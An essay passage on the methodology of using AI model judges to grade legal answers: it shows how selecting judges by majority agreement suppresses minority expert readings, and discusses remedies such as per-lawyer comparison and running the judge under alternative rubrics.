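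None of the 26 model judges in the Thai study reproduced the minority examiner's reading. Choosing a judge by its agreement with the majority makes such readings more likely to disappear. Suppose ten lawyers grade 100 answers and agree on 80. On the other 20, seven lawyers pass the answer and three fail it for omitting a section number. A judge that passes all 20 matches the majority on all 100 answers, while one that fails six of them, in proportion to the lawyers' votes, matches on only 94. Researchers would choose the first judge, although the error rate it finds in the answers is 6 percentage points lower than the average lawyer's.

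Eric Posner, a co-author of *Grading Machines*, defends model judges in a University of Chicago Law School article. He argues that an exam has no objective grade, only a "distribution of reasonable grades", and that professors tire and their standards drift as they grade a stack of exams. On this view, a model judge whose grades fall within the reasonable range does no worse than a professor, and its consistency makes it fairer.

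This reply is a good one for a single exam, where the student would otherwise get one professor's opinion. It is weaker for a published error rate, because a single model judge, like a lone reviewer, applies the same reading to every answer.

Researchers can preserve some of the minority's influence by comparing the judge with individual lawyers' grades when they make the correction. In the example, the three stricter lawyers then raise the corrected error rate by 6 points on average. They have no effect on it if researchers first reduce the lawyers' grades to a majority verdict.

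Changing the rubric might also help. Posner notes that a more structured rubric brings a model closer to a particular professor's approach, though it leaves less room for unexpected answers. Researchers could therefore run the judge once under a rule that a missing section number is decisive and again under a rule that it is minor, then report both error rates. They would still need to check each version against the grades of lawyers who hold that view.

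Some objections to AI grading concern fairness to students more than accuracy. Daniel Schwarcz, another co-author of *Grading Machines*, told the ABA Journal that students expect a person to grade their exams, and he refuses to let AI grade them first. That expectation doesn't apply to testing a research tool, so it is no reason to avoid model judges there.

*Grading Machines* suggests having a model flag exams for a second look when its grade differs sharply from the professor's. Legal reviewers could do the same with answers in the experts' sample. But a model judge that follows the majority view will also flag grades from lawyers who hold a minority view, so the second look should begin with the lawyer's reasons for the grade.
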